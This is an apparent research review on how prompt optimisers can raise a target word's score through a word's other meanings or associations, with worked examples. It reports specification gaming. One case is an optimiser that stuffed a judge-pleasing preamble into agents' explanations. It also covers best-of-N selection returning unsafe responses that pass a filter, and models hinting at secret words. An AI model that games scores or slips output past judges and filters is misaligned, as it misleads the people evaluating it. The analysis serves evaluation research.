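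An optimiser that adds words related to its target may therefore gain a lot where the text allows many possible words, but gain nothing or do worse where it allows few. However, BERT is a small, old model, and the study did not establish whether models that read only from left to right behave the same way.

Ambiguity also caused trouble in preparing the test. For 72 target words, the sampled sentence used the target in a sense that didn't match the prime. The researchers replaced these sentences by hand and discarded 28 items they couldn't fix. This was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the cases in which the prime supports one meaning and the sentence requires another, so we can't learn from the results how those two influences combine.

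### Semantic leakage

Misra and colleagues measured the probability of one chosen word. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, let models write freely and examined the text. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o completed the sentence with "school bus driver". In another completion, a man who liked koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. Gonen and colleagues named this effect semantic leakage, meaning that an irrelevant word in the prompt influences what a model generates.

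They wrote 109 test prompts by hand, each containing a concept such as "koalas", and paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out. A similarity measure then compared the concept with what the model wrote in each case. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage:

```
score = 1      if the test output is closer to the concept than the control output is
        0.5    if the two are equally close
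        0      if the control output is closer
```

If the concept has no influence, the test output should be closer about as often as the control output, which gives a Leak-Rate of 50%. If the test output is closer in 70 of 100 pairs, the control output is closer in 20, and the other 10 are ties, the Leak-Rate is 75%.

Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families, usually with ten outputs per prompt at each of four randomness settings. Using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing their individual tokens, they found Leak-Rates from 66.8% to 78.1%, with GPT-4o at 76.9%. Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the versions without that training. Leakage also appeared in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that began in one of those languages and ended in English.

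The figures depend heavily on the similarity measure. GPT-4o scored 70.4% with a second measure and 85.0% with a third, from OpenAI. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged which output was closer to the concept. For the largest instruction-trained Llama model, their answers gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic measures. The effect is clearly real, but some of the automatic scores probably overstate it. The Leak-Rate also records only the direction of each difference, so an output barely closer to the concept counts as much as one entirely about it.

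Some of the prompts contained idioms, whose literal meaning should not affect the continuation. In one, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak and stayed at home the next day because she "got hurt in her", which GPT-4o completed with "ankle". In another, somebody gave a project the green light, and GPT-3.5 then described a bright green envelope.

The green envelope is the more convincing of the two examples. The "cold feet" prompt asks for an injured part of the body, and people often injure their ankles, so GPT-4o might have written "ankle" even without the idiom. Judging such a case requires comparing it with many outputs from the control prompt, so the Leak-Rate is more informative than any single example.

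Image generators have a similar problem with ambiguous words. Gonen and colleagues cite Rassin and colleagues (2022), who found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often showed the unintended sense of a word together with the intended one. For example, a prompt for a zebra and a street produced a zebra beside a zebra crossing.

### When the concept belongs to somebody else

Semantic leakage might be a crude kind of inference. If a prompt gives only one fact about a man, a model may use it to guess others, and perhaps people who like yellow are slightly more likely to drive school buses. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* with 246 prompts, each containing an irrelevant concept and written in three forms. In the first, "he" liked koalas and the model had to name "his" favourite food. The second replaced both pronouns with the name Henry. In the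 third, Henry liked koalas but the model had to name Michael's favourite food.

All nine models tested had Leak-Rates above 50% in the third form, and four leaked more when the concept belonged to another person than when it belonged to the same person. Leakage can therefore occur without the model building a profile of one person.

But the leakage isn't entirely irrational. People usually write consecutive sentences that are related, so a model trained on such text might reasonably predict that a sentence about Michael will continue the theme of koalas. The experiment rules out an inference about the person, but not one about what writers tend to do.

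Chen and colleagues then asked whether gender stereotypes work in the same way. They chose 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. In the direct condition somebody shopped at the store, and in the indirect condition somebody only walked past it. The models had to state the person's likely gender. Walking past something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, the shift in the indirect condition was 73% as large as in the direct condition.

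For four of the models, they also measured the effect on the next word's probability. After the opening sentence, they added up the probabilities of "she", "female" and their variants, did the same for the male words, and calculated

```
ΔLOR = log( P(female) / P(male) ) with the concept
     − log( P(female) / P(male) ) with a neutral sentence
```

They reversed the sign for concepts associated with men, so that a positive value always means a shift towards the stereotype. The values averaged 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect. Since e^0.66 is about 1.9, just having the concept in the scene nearly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender.

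For a single pair of words such as "she" and "he", each logarithm in this formula is a logit difference. An optimiser that tries to raise the logit difference between "she" and "he" could therefore make progress by having a character walk past a cosmetics store, without saying anything about who the character is.

The control sentences were not perfectly matched, since even gender-neutral concepts moved the models slightly towards female words in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23. This offset cancels when the concepts for women and men are averaged, but it affects the figures for each group. The prompts were also very short, and a single mention may well have less effect in a page of text. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash were small, with three to eight billion parameters.

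### Repeated structures and repeated words

A sentence can also influence the structure of the next one. English speakers can say that a woman "gave the man the book" or "gave the book to the man", and they are more likely to use the structure they have just heard or read, an effect called structural priming. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested seven models for this effect by giving them a complete sentence with one of the two structures and then the beginning of another sentence.

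All seven models produced the structure more often after a sentence that used it than with no earlier sentence, after a sentence that used neither structure, or after one that used the opposite structure. The effect was usually stronger when the new sentence reused a noun from the first, but the shared noun makes it hard to separate the effect of a coherent topic from that of simply repeating words.

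When a model copied the prime's structure, it also tended to copy more of its words and stay closer to its topic. With unrelated opening sentences, the average similarity in meaning between the prime and the completion for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was 0.36 when it reused the structure and 0.26 when it did not. The corresponding BLEU scores, which measure overlap in words and phrases, were 6.66 and 4.27. Shared structure probably accounts for some of the extra overlap, since two sentences built the same way are likely to share words such as "to". Pucci and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether copying the structure leads a model to repeat words or repeating words leads it to copy the structure.

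These effects make it harder to explain why an optimiser succeeds. Editing a sentence usually changes its topic, vocabulary and structure together, and each change can raise the probability of a target word. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that a word's second meaning was responsible.

### Writing around a hidden word

The filter in the "dog" experiment rejected prompts that contained the target word. A test by Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, suggests that such a ban removes little of the word's influence. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and chose the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

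None of the stories contained the secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In another condition, Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme, image or word that a reader might associate with the secret word. The table gives the percentage of correct choices under both instructions.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
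|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

A score well below 50% is also informative, because someone who knows about the pattern can reverse the answers. Under the stricter instruction, most models wrote stories so remote from the secret that the second copy regularly picked the wrong one. When the secret was "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. The stricter instruction did make the exact word much harder to name. With up to 20 guesses, the models named it in 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 of 210 under the milder instruction.

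Leakage depended heavily on the kind of text, and also on the size of the model. Short jokes contained no leakage, mostly because the models produced the same few jokes whatever the secret was. In stories, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Chen and colleagues found leakage in Llama models of the same small sizes, but their prompts put the concept directly before a short completion, whereas a small model writing a story produces several hundred words, over which its instructions can lose their effect.

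When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid all associations, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper". Only the story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A reader who guessed "lighthouse" from a single lighthouse story would have been wrong every time, which is why the comparison between two stories is necessary.

The instructions in these prompts are about the secret word, so it isn't quite irrelevant. Holtzman and West also used models as readers and haven't yet run a formal test with people.

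### From reaction times to probabilities

Human priming experiments mostly measure how quickly someone recognises a word on a screen. A language model has no comparable reaction time, because it normally does the same amount of computation for a likely token as for an unlikely one. Priming in a model is a change in a word's conditional probability, which is its probability given the text before it (or, for BERT, around it). Misra and colleagues therefore say that they were not trying to simulate the human experiments directly.

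The two measures are related, though. People take longer to read words to which language models assign a low probability, and such words produce a larger electrical response in the brain. Both people and BERT also show less priming when a sentence already narrows down the next word. It is therefore reasonable to look in models for the effects that psychologists have found in people, as long as one measures them there.

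Some of the human findings have no obvious counterpart in language models. In Swinney's experiment, the unsuitable meaning of "bugs" lost its effect within about a second. In a model no time passes in that sense, and the word stays in the prompt, where it can influence every later token. This might be why a green light can still lead to a green envelope a sentence later, but Gonen and colleagues didn't test their prompts on people and left the comparison with human priming for future work. Rodd and colleagues' 20-minute effect doesn't carry over simply either, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. An earlier sentence therefore affects a later answer only if it is still part of the input.

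Cues may also differ in strength between models and people. Pucci and colleagues cite evidence that models are more sensitive than people to repeated words. They also cite a 2023 study by Digutsch and Kosinski, which found that overlap in meaning predicts priming better in GPT-3 than in people. Pucci and colleagues did not compare their results with human answers to the same sentences, and they warn that the direction of the effect on individual items can differ between models and people.

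If models also favour a word's dominant meaning, as people do in the subordinate bias effect, an optimiser should need fewer or smaller edits to make a word likely through that meaning than through a rarer one. A designer who intends the rarer meaning would then face a higher risk of an ambiguity exploit. Human reading times can't show whether this is true of a given model, but one could test it by adding equally long sentences about each meaning to the same story and comparing how much each raises the logit difference.

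## How a score can rise through the wrong meaning

The softmax has a single entry for the token "rash", which covers both the adjective meaning "hasty" and the noun for irritated skin. The logit difference therefore measures only how probable the word has become, whichever meaning is easier for an optimiser to reach.

### Adding up the senses

Let w be a word form, c the text before it and s one of the word's senses. Whenever a model produces w, the word has one of its senses in the finished text, so the probability of the form is a sum:

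```
p(w | c) = Σ p(w, s | c)      summed over all senses s of w
```

The term p(w, s | c) is the probability that the next word is w and has sense s. If we ignore rarer senses, p(w | c) for "rash" is the sum of two terms, one for hasty and one for the skin condition. If either term grows by 0.1 while the other stays the same, p(w | c) grows by 0.1, so a score that depends only on p(w | c) is the same whichever term grew.

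This is a rule of probability, so it holds for any model. But it assumes that each use of a word has exactly one sense, which is false for puns and doubtful for WordNet's two adjective senses of "rash".

The separate terms are harder to measure than their total. Suppose a story ends with "By Friday the senator had a". If the next word is "rash", the sense is still open, because the text could go on "plan to close two hospitals" or "on both arms". The model outputs a probability for the next token but none for its sense. Someone has to let the model finish the text, preferably many times, then read the results and assign a sense to each. The share of completions with sense s estimates p(s | w, c), and

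```
p(w, s | c) = p(w | c) · p(s | w, c)
```

Lekkas, Schneider-Kamp and Augenstein (2020), in *Multi-Sense Language Modelling*, tried to make a model output both factors by predicting the next word and then choosing among that word's senses. Even when given the correct word, their best version found the right sense of ambiguous words only 61% of the time on one collection of tests, compared with 62% for always choosing the sense most frequent in the training data. On text from the corpus it had trained on, it scored 80%, against 62% for the most frequent sense. The models were tiny by today's standards, but they also had only the preceding text to use, which may not settle the sense, as the senator's story shows.

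Reading the completed text can reveal a wrong sense, but not a wrong association that helped to produce the right one. If the story ends with "The senator's plan was", the word "rash" can only be an adjective there. A sentence about shingles might still make "rash" more probable, and every completion would then describe a hasty plan. The sum would count the whole gain under the intended sense.

### A worked example

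The probabilities in this table are invented. They are for the story that ends "By Friday the senator had a". The designers want the next word to be "rash", meaning hasty, but the natural next word is "sound", as in "a sound plan".

| | "rash", hasty | "rash", skin | "rash", total | "sound" | Rise in logit difference | Rise counting only hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.0205 | 0.200 | | |
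| Honest edit | 0.120 | 0.0005 | 0.1205 | 0.060 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Wrong-sense edit | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 2.97 | 0.92 |

At baseline the logit difference is log(0.0205 / 0.200), or −2.28. The honest edit raises it to 0.70 and the wrong-sense edit raises it to 0.69, so the score gives an optimiser almost no basis for choosing between them.

The last column leaves the skin sense out of the calculation. The honest edit gains 3.00 and the wrong-sense edit only 0.92. But even 0.92 makes the wrong-sense edit look better than it is. The edit reduced the probability of the hasty sense from 0.020 to 0.015, which alone would lower the score by 0.29. The score rose because the probability of "sound" fell from 0.200 to 0.060, which adds 1.20. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to look at the two words separately therefore still applies once the senses are separated.

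"Sound" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a noise. The table counts all the word's meanings together, but an optimiser could raise the score by making any one of them less likely.

### One vector for every meaning

Language models identify words by their written form, in both input and output. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) uses the word "bank" to explain the input side. A table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same vector, whether the text is about loans or rivers. The model's layers then combine this vector with information from the preceding text, so "bank" ends up with a different vector in each context.

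Older systems such as word2vec had only one vector for each word. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) found that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the word's separate senses. For "tie", one vector in the sum would represent the article of clothing and others would represent the remaining senses.

On the output side, modern models still use one fixed vector per token. The logit is a dot product, which means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

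```
logit(w) = h · v_w
```

Here h is the model's final vector at the end of the prompt, and v_w is the output vector of the token w. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes these output vectors as "global and independent to the context". Editing the prompt changes h but not v_w, and any edit that moves h further in the direction of v_w raises the logit of w.

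Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer an account of what v_w contains. A model has far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so tokens have to share directions. On this account, a token's output vector is a weighted sum of the directions of its features. For "rash", ignoring everything except the two meanings, that gives

```
logit(rash) = a_haste · (d_haste · h) + a_skin · (d_skin · h)
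```

where d_haste and d_skin are feature directions and a_haste and a_skin are their weights. A sentence about shingles increases the second part, and one about a rushed vote increases the first.

The derivation assumes that only a few features are active at a time. There is also little direct evidence about ambiguous words. Saurez and colleagues used Llama 3 8B's own vectors for class names to sort descriptions of fruits and companies, including the fruit apple and the company Apple. Accuracy was 69% with a single "Apple" vector for both and 65.7% with separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". This fits the idea that one vector can hold both meanings, but the single-vector version also had one fewer class to choose from, which makes sorting easier.

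The two senses in the earlier sum add up in the probability, but the two features here add up in the logit, so their effects on the odds multiply. If a sentence about haste adds 1.5 to the logit and a sentence about skin adds another 1.5, the logit rises by 3. The result doesn't show how much of the new probability belongs to each meaning, so one still has to read the completions.

Output vectors don't have to be fixed. Chang and colleagues tested designs in which words already in the text get an output vector computed from their context. These designs predicted text somewhat better than standard GPT-2, but they wouldn't help with a target word that a filter keeps out of the prompt, because that word would still have only its fixed vector.

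### What happens between input and output

A model does distinguish a word's meanings in its intermediate layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave three models pairs of sentences that used the same word with two different meanings. At every layer, they compared the word's two vectors using cosine distance, which is 0 when vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. The table gives the mean distance for homonyms in GPT-2 and the median distance in the other two models.

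| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together. Scott and colleagues applied the output layer to each intermediate vector to see which token the model would predict from it. These predictions, by contrast, differed most between the two sentences in the last layers. Words with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device, showed the same pattern.

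They also copied a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. For homonyms, this reproduced 23% to 34% of the first sentence's top ten predictions when done in the early layers, 66% to 79% in the middle layers, and 95% to 97% in the late layers. The middle-layer figures are better evidence that the vectors carry the meaning, because copying a vector in the late layers replaces nearly everything the model uses for its next prediction, so the prediction has to change whatever the vector contains.

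Some of the sentences are also a poor test for models that read from left to right. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about going to the bank to deposit money. In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so nothing yet indicates a river. An example pair for the copying experiment is worse, because "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to and including "bank". Some of the measured distance must therefore come from differences in the preceding words rather than from meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the same word in reordered sentences, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat. In Llama's middle layers, the distance was 0.22 for the reordered sentences and 0.55 for homonyms. Word order alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but the reordered sentences also had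 much more similar vocabulary than the homonym sentences.

The study concerns words already in the text, whereas an optimiser's target is a word the model has yet to produce. Still, it suggests that an ambiguity exploit can work even when the model distinguishes the word's meanings. A model may represent a skin rash quite differently from a rash decision, yet the score can still rise because it depends only on the final logits. The late convergence is also one reason to be wary of filters that measure similarity between final vectors.

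Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, studied the question by making their own homonyms. In a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories, they picked pairs of very dissimilar words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word. In the recipes, "structure" and "marmelade" became "structalade". An ideal model of the altered text would give "structalade" the sum of the two original words' probabilities. This is the same sum over senses as before, but here the researchers know the sense of every occurrence.

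They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 50 versions of the texts, with up to 50 invented words in each. When an invented word replaced every occurrence of the original words, the models predicted the next token more accurately overall, and the gain closely followed the reduction in vocabulary relative to the length of the text. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the tokeniser splits invented words into pieces, and once the first piece has appeared, the rest are easy to guess.

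When the invented word replaced only half of the occurrences, so that it had synonyms as real words do, overall accuracy didn't change significantly. In both set-ups, the models did worse on passages containing the artificial homonyms than on other passages, and in the second they also did worse on passages with the original words. Merging similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya", didn't have this effect. So average accuracy over all text can improve while accuracy remains lower on passages with ambiguous words.

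Regneri and colleagues then compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with versions that named one of the original words. Naming the word moved the model's internal activity towards its meaning, mainly in the middle layers, which agrees with Scott and colleagues. Without that clue, the activity was closer to the more frequent of the two words. This is some evidence that models favour a dominant meaning, as human readers do, although these models had only six layers. Regneri and colleagues didn't run a prompt optimiser on them. Doing so would be informative, because they could use the original model to check directly which of the two words an edit had made more likely.

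### Rare exploits in long searches

An exploit that a single attempt would almost never produce can become the usual result of a long search. Suppose each independent try has a 1% chance of producing a wrong-sense edit that outscores every honest one. The chance that a run of N tries contains at least one such edit is

```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^N
```

If each candidate prompt independently has a 1% chance of exploiting the wrong meaning of a word, the chance that at least one of 150 candidates does so is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. The optimiser keeps the candidate with the highest score, so if exploits outscore the other candidates, it returns one in about 78% of runs. Someone who checked ten random candidates would have about a 90% chance of seeing no exploits.

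*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) derives the same formula for a system that draws N responses from a model, discards those that a safety filter rejects and returns the one with the highest reward score. If 1% of draws are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore all the safe ones, the system returns an unsafe response about 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues show that this can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the reward score are tiny, because selection depends on the few highest-scoring responses.

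It also depends on how often good candidates reach the same heights. In the worked example, the honest edit scores slightly higher than the wrong-sense edit, 2.98 to 2.97, so the optimiser returns the exploit only if it finds no honest edit that good. If each kind has a 1% chance per try and nothing else scores as high, the probability of this over 150 tries is

```
0.99^150 − 0.98^150 = 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17
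```

If the honest edit has only a 0.1% chance per try, the probability rises to 0.67. The risk is therefore greatest in stories where the intended meaning is hard to make likely, such as a story that has already praised the senator's plan at length.

These calculations require independent tries from a fixed source. Repeatedly asking a language model for a fresh rewrite of the same story comes close to that. Tries in GCG and EPO aren't independent, because each round starts from the best candidates of the previous one, and Wachi and colleagues exclude such stepwise searches from their results. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, EPO scores up to 76,800 candidates in a run, but most are near copies of one another. An early edit that happens to introduce "fever" might make further medical words raise the score more and lead the whole run towards the wrong sense, while another run might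 never come near that sense.

The 78% figure also assumes that the 1% chance per try applies to the particular story, rather than being an average across stories. If a tenth of stories had a 10% chance per try and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but the exploit would turn up in only about 10% of runs, because nearly every run on the vulnerable stories would find it and no other run would.

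### Does more optimisation make it worse?

Researchers often call the effort put into a search, such as the number of candidates or rounds, optimisation pressure. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares three ways of applying it to an imperfect score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. Wahi argues that all three can exploit the same flaw in a score, but that none is always the most dangerous. The paper relies on mathematics, a small numerical illustration and published cases, and includes no new experiments on language models.

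The main case of prompt rewriting comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on optimisers that revised the instructions of agents reviewing contracts. A language model judged whether an agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. This resembles an ambiguity exploit because the score depended on words that were supposed to indicate a meaning, but it isn't one, since no word changed its sense. The test sets were small and each figure comes from one run, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a jump of that size, because repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case.

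*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selecting the highest-scoring output to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so choosing from more candidates doesn't necessarily make the result worse.

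Wahi's illustration contains two of these patterns. It has five possible outputs, each with a stated probability, true quality and score. In one version, the score overrates two rare, poor outputs. With the published values, true quality rises from 0.31 for a single try to 0.68 for the best of eight, then falls to 0.24 for the best of 150. In the other version, the score overrates the most common output, and choosing the better of just two candidates cuts true quality to 0.18. An exploit that relies on a word's rare meaning resembles the first version, and one that relies on its dominant meaning may resemble the second.

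Limiting how far an optimiser can move from its starting behaviour might seem a natural safeguard. Wahi measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence d, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. If the score's error on a single output varies over a range of at most M, then

```
change in average error ≤ M · √(d / 2)
d ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n      for the best of n candidates
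```

The bound is correct but far too loose for a search with 150 tries. If the error is 1 for the 1% exploit and 0 for everything else, M is 1. With ten candidates, the bound allows the average error to rise by 0.84, but it actually rises by only 0.09. With 20 or more candidates, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible change, so it rules out nothing.

Wahi also shows that if one method can produce everything a second method can, its worst case is at least as bad. EPO can in principle write any string of tokens, including every sentence GPT-4o might propose, so its worst exploit is at least as bad as GPT-4o's. But this doesn't establish which method finds an exploit sooner, and GPT-4o has the advantage of changing whole sentences at once.

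Wahi also warns that a larger distance needn't mean a larger error, giving an example in which a divergence of 0.013 allows a worse error than one of 0.280. The senator's story supports the warning. If the remaining probability is spread over other words in the same proportions as before, the honest edit changes the next-word probabilities by a divergence of 0.182 and the wrong-sense edit by 0.181, so no sensible limit on that distance would allow one and forbid the other. Counting the two senses of "rash" as separate outcomes gives 0.18 for the honest edit and 0.53 for the wrong-sense edit, because the latter makes a very rare meaning common. That gap depends on the skin sense being rare to begin with. If the story had already mentioned a doctor, the wrong-sense edit would have produced a smaller divergence.

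## Recorded cases of optimisers using another meaning

The senator's story was invented, and there is very little direct published evidence of a real optimiser reaching its target through another meaning of a word. Graham and colleagues printed one example and counted three in a small sample, and researchers who attacked an image generator in 2023 described two more. It's doubtful whether the word in the printed example changed meaning at all.

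### The story task

Graham and colleagues presented their benchmark in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its story task has 100 handwritten stories, of which 61 are everyday scenes and 39 test for prejudice. In one of the prejudice stories, Zara wears a hijab to a job interview and the interviewer finds her appearance "apt" or "odd". Each story has one natural last word and five alternatives, which makes 500 combinations. The main evaluation uses only the first alternative, which is always a single token.

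The healthcare story begins "The young politician proposed a new healthcare plan." The editable sentence comes next, and the story ends "Economic experts analysing the proposal found it to be", where the natural word is "sound" and the target is "rash". EPO starts from the original middle sentence and swaps one token at a time. The original is on the first line here and EPO's result is on the second:

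```
He       had  worked    with  policy    researchers  and  studied       similar  systems  internationally
Quality  had  pictures  with  shingles  indeed       is   predominance  plus     fever    headache
```

Both versions have 11 words, and "had" and "with" are still in their original places. "Shingles" replaced "policy", and "fever" replaced "systems". The paper doesn't give the order of the swaps, so it's unclear whether an early medical word led to the others. The opening sentence already mentions healthcare, which may have made medical words easier to introduce.

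For the same story, GPT-4o wrote that the proposal had been "crafted in a matter of days", and a human writer described the politician hastily compiling a plan under pressure. Both use the intended meaning. GCG produced a jumble containing "Rash" and "fibroblasts", a type of cell found in skin. EPO-Assist wrote "Many criticized the politician's proposals as rash and thoughtless", which uses the intended meaning but contains the target word. That sentence appears in an earlier draft of the paper, in which GPT-4o's instructions included the target word. The later instructions describe the word as unknown.

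The same draft gives average gains in the logit difference for 66 stories. An output counts as fluent here if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9.

| Method | Number of outputs | Average gain, all outputs | Average gain, best fluent output for each story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 449 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| EPO | 715 | 1.03 | 3.91 |
| EPO-Assist | 528 | 0.86 | 3.07 |
| Human writers | 66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

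Much of the gap between people and the two methods in the last column comes from picking the best of several attempts. People wrote only one sentence per story, while EPO had about 11 outputs to choose from and GPT-4o about 7. GPT-4o writes ordinary sentences about the story and scores close to EPO, so an optimiser doesn't generally need a second meaning to do well at this task.

### Whether "rash" changed its meaning

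Like "The senator's plan was", the end of the healthcare story needs an adjective. A plan can be found "to be rash", but the skin condition would need an article, as in "a rash". Nearly all of the gain in the sum over senses would therefore belong to the intended sense, however odd the middle sentence is.

Graham and colleagues write that "shingles" primes the model towards the medical definition. A more cautious explanation is semantic leakage, in which words about illness made the token "rash" more likely without the model adopting that definition.

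The grammatical argument isn't conclusive. Doctors' notes often leave out articles, and after a string of loose medical words a model might read the rest of the story as more medical words. Letting the model continue past "rash" would give some evidence. A continuation such as "and blisters" would suggest the skin condition, while "and unaffordable" would suggest a description of the plan.

Some of the gain may come from removing the original sentence rather than from anything to do with "rash". That sentence described a politician who had consulted researchers and studied other countries' systems, which is a good reason to call the plan sound. Replacing it with almost anything else should therefore lower the logit of "sound" and raise the logit difference. Measuring the contribution of the medical words would require comparing the edit with an equally garbled sentence without medical words.

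The edit is an ambiguity exploit under either explanation, because the definition covers unintended associations as well as unintended senses. But as evidence that an optimiser can make a model misread a word, it is weaker than it appears.

### Counts from twenty stories

Graham and colleagues also inspected a random sample of 20 stories by hand and counted three kinds of specification gaming. The percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of underlying rates compatible with each count.

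| Strategy | EPO | EPO-Assist | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted the target word | 8 (22–61%) | 2 (3–30%) | 8 (22–61%) |
| Used another meaning | 1 (1–24%) | 0 (0–16%) | 2 (3–30%) |
| Reversed the sentence with a conjunction | 1 (1–24%) | 0 (0–16%) | 0 (0–16%) |

The paper's text and its table disagree about GCG, so the last column is less certain than the others. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

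```
( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Here n is the number of stories, p is the observed share and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. EPO used another meaning in one story out of 20, so p is 0.05 and the interval for its underlying rate is 0.9% to 23.6%. The sample is also far too small to rank the three methods by how often they use another meaning. Even the gap between 8 and 2 for inserting the target word is not decisive, since two methods with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

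EPO inserted the target word in eight edits and used another meaning in one. The second count may be low because EPO could write "rash" itself and had little need to mention shingles. When Thompson and colleagues banned "dog", EPO used "canine" instead, and a similar ban here might push some of the eight edits towards related words, including words related to a second meaning. If the categories don't overlap, EPO used another meaning in 1 of the 12 stories where it did not insert the target, or about 8%.

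The rate also depends on the choice of target words. "Injured" and "inept", two of the benchmark's targets, have no unrelated second meaning to exploit. The rate for words that do have one must be higher than the rate for all stories, but the counts don't show by how much.

How to label an edit is also uncertain. In the hiking story, EPO changed "and packed extra water" to "yet chose unsuitable gear". The paper presents this as the kind of edit the designers expected, although "yet" reverses what the sentence implies, and the paper lists reversing a sentence with a conjunction as specification gaming. The paper also says EPO does this "often", but the sample contains one case. With counts this low, a second labeller who disagreed about one edit could double a rate or reduce it to zero.

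### The fluency filter

For its main results, the benchmark reports each method's highest-scoring output with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. None of GCG's outputs in the story task fell within that range, so an evaluation that applied this filter would have excluded both of GCG's recorded uses of another meaning.

It is unclear whether the shingles sentence passed. Graham and colleagues plot its cross-entropy but don't give the value. Their example outputs include the sentence, but they also include GCG outputs that failed.

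The sentence is not good English, but the upper limit is generous. A mean cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 8,100 per token. The least fluent of the three "dog" prompts, with its code symbols and loose words, would have passed. A value of 9 is also almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues found for ordinary text. This comparison is only approximate because the two papers measured cross-entropy with different models.

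Graham and colleagues checked that cross-entropy reflects what people regard as fluent. Five annotators rated 80 sentences from 0 to 5, and ranking the sentences by average rating gave nearly the same order as ranking them by cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But the annotators judged only fluency. A sentence such as "He had shingles that spring, with a fever and a headache" should easily pass both the filter and the annotators, and it would bring in the same medical associations.

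### A bat and a ball

An optimiser can also take its score from a picture that a model draws. The change of meaning is then easier to confirm, because a picture of a bat normally shows which kind it is.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, attacked Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights are public. They wanted small changes to a prompt that would stop the generator from drawing the object the prompt named. A separate model called CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, served as the classifier. The search tried to reduce

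```
max( 0, h_y − h_other + κ )
```

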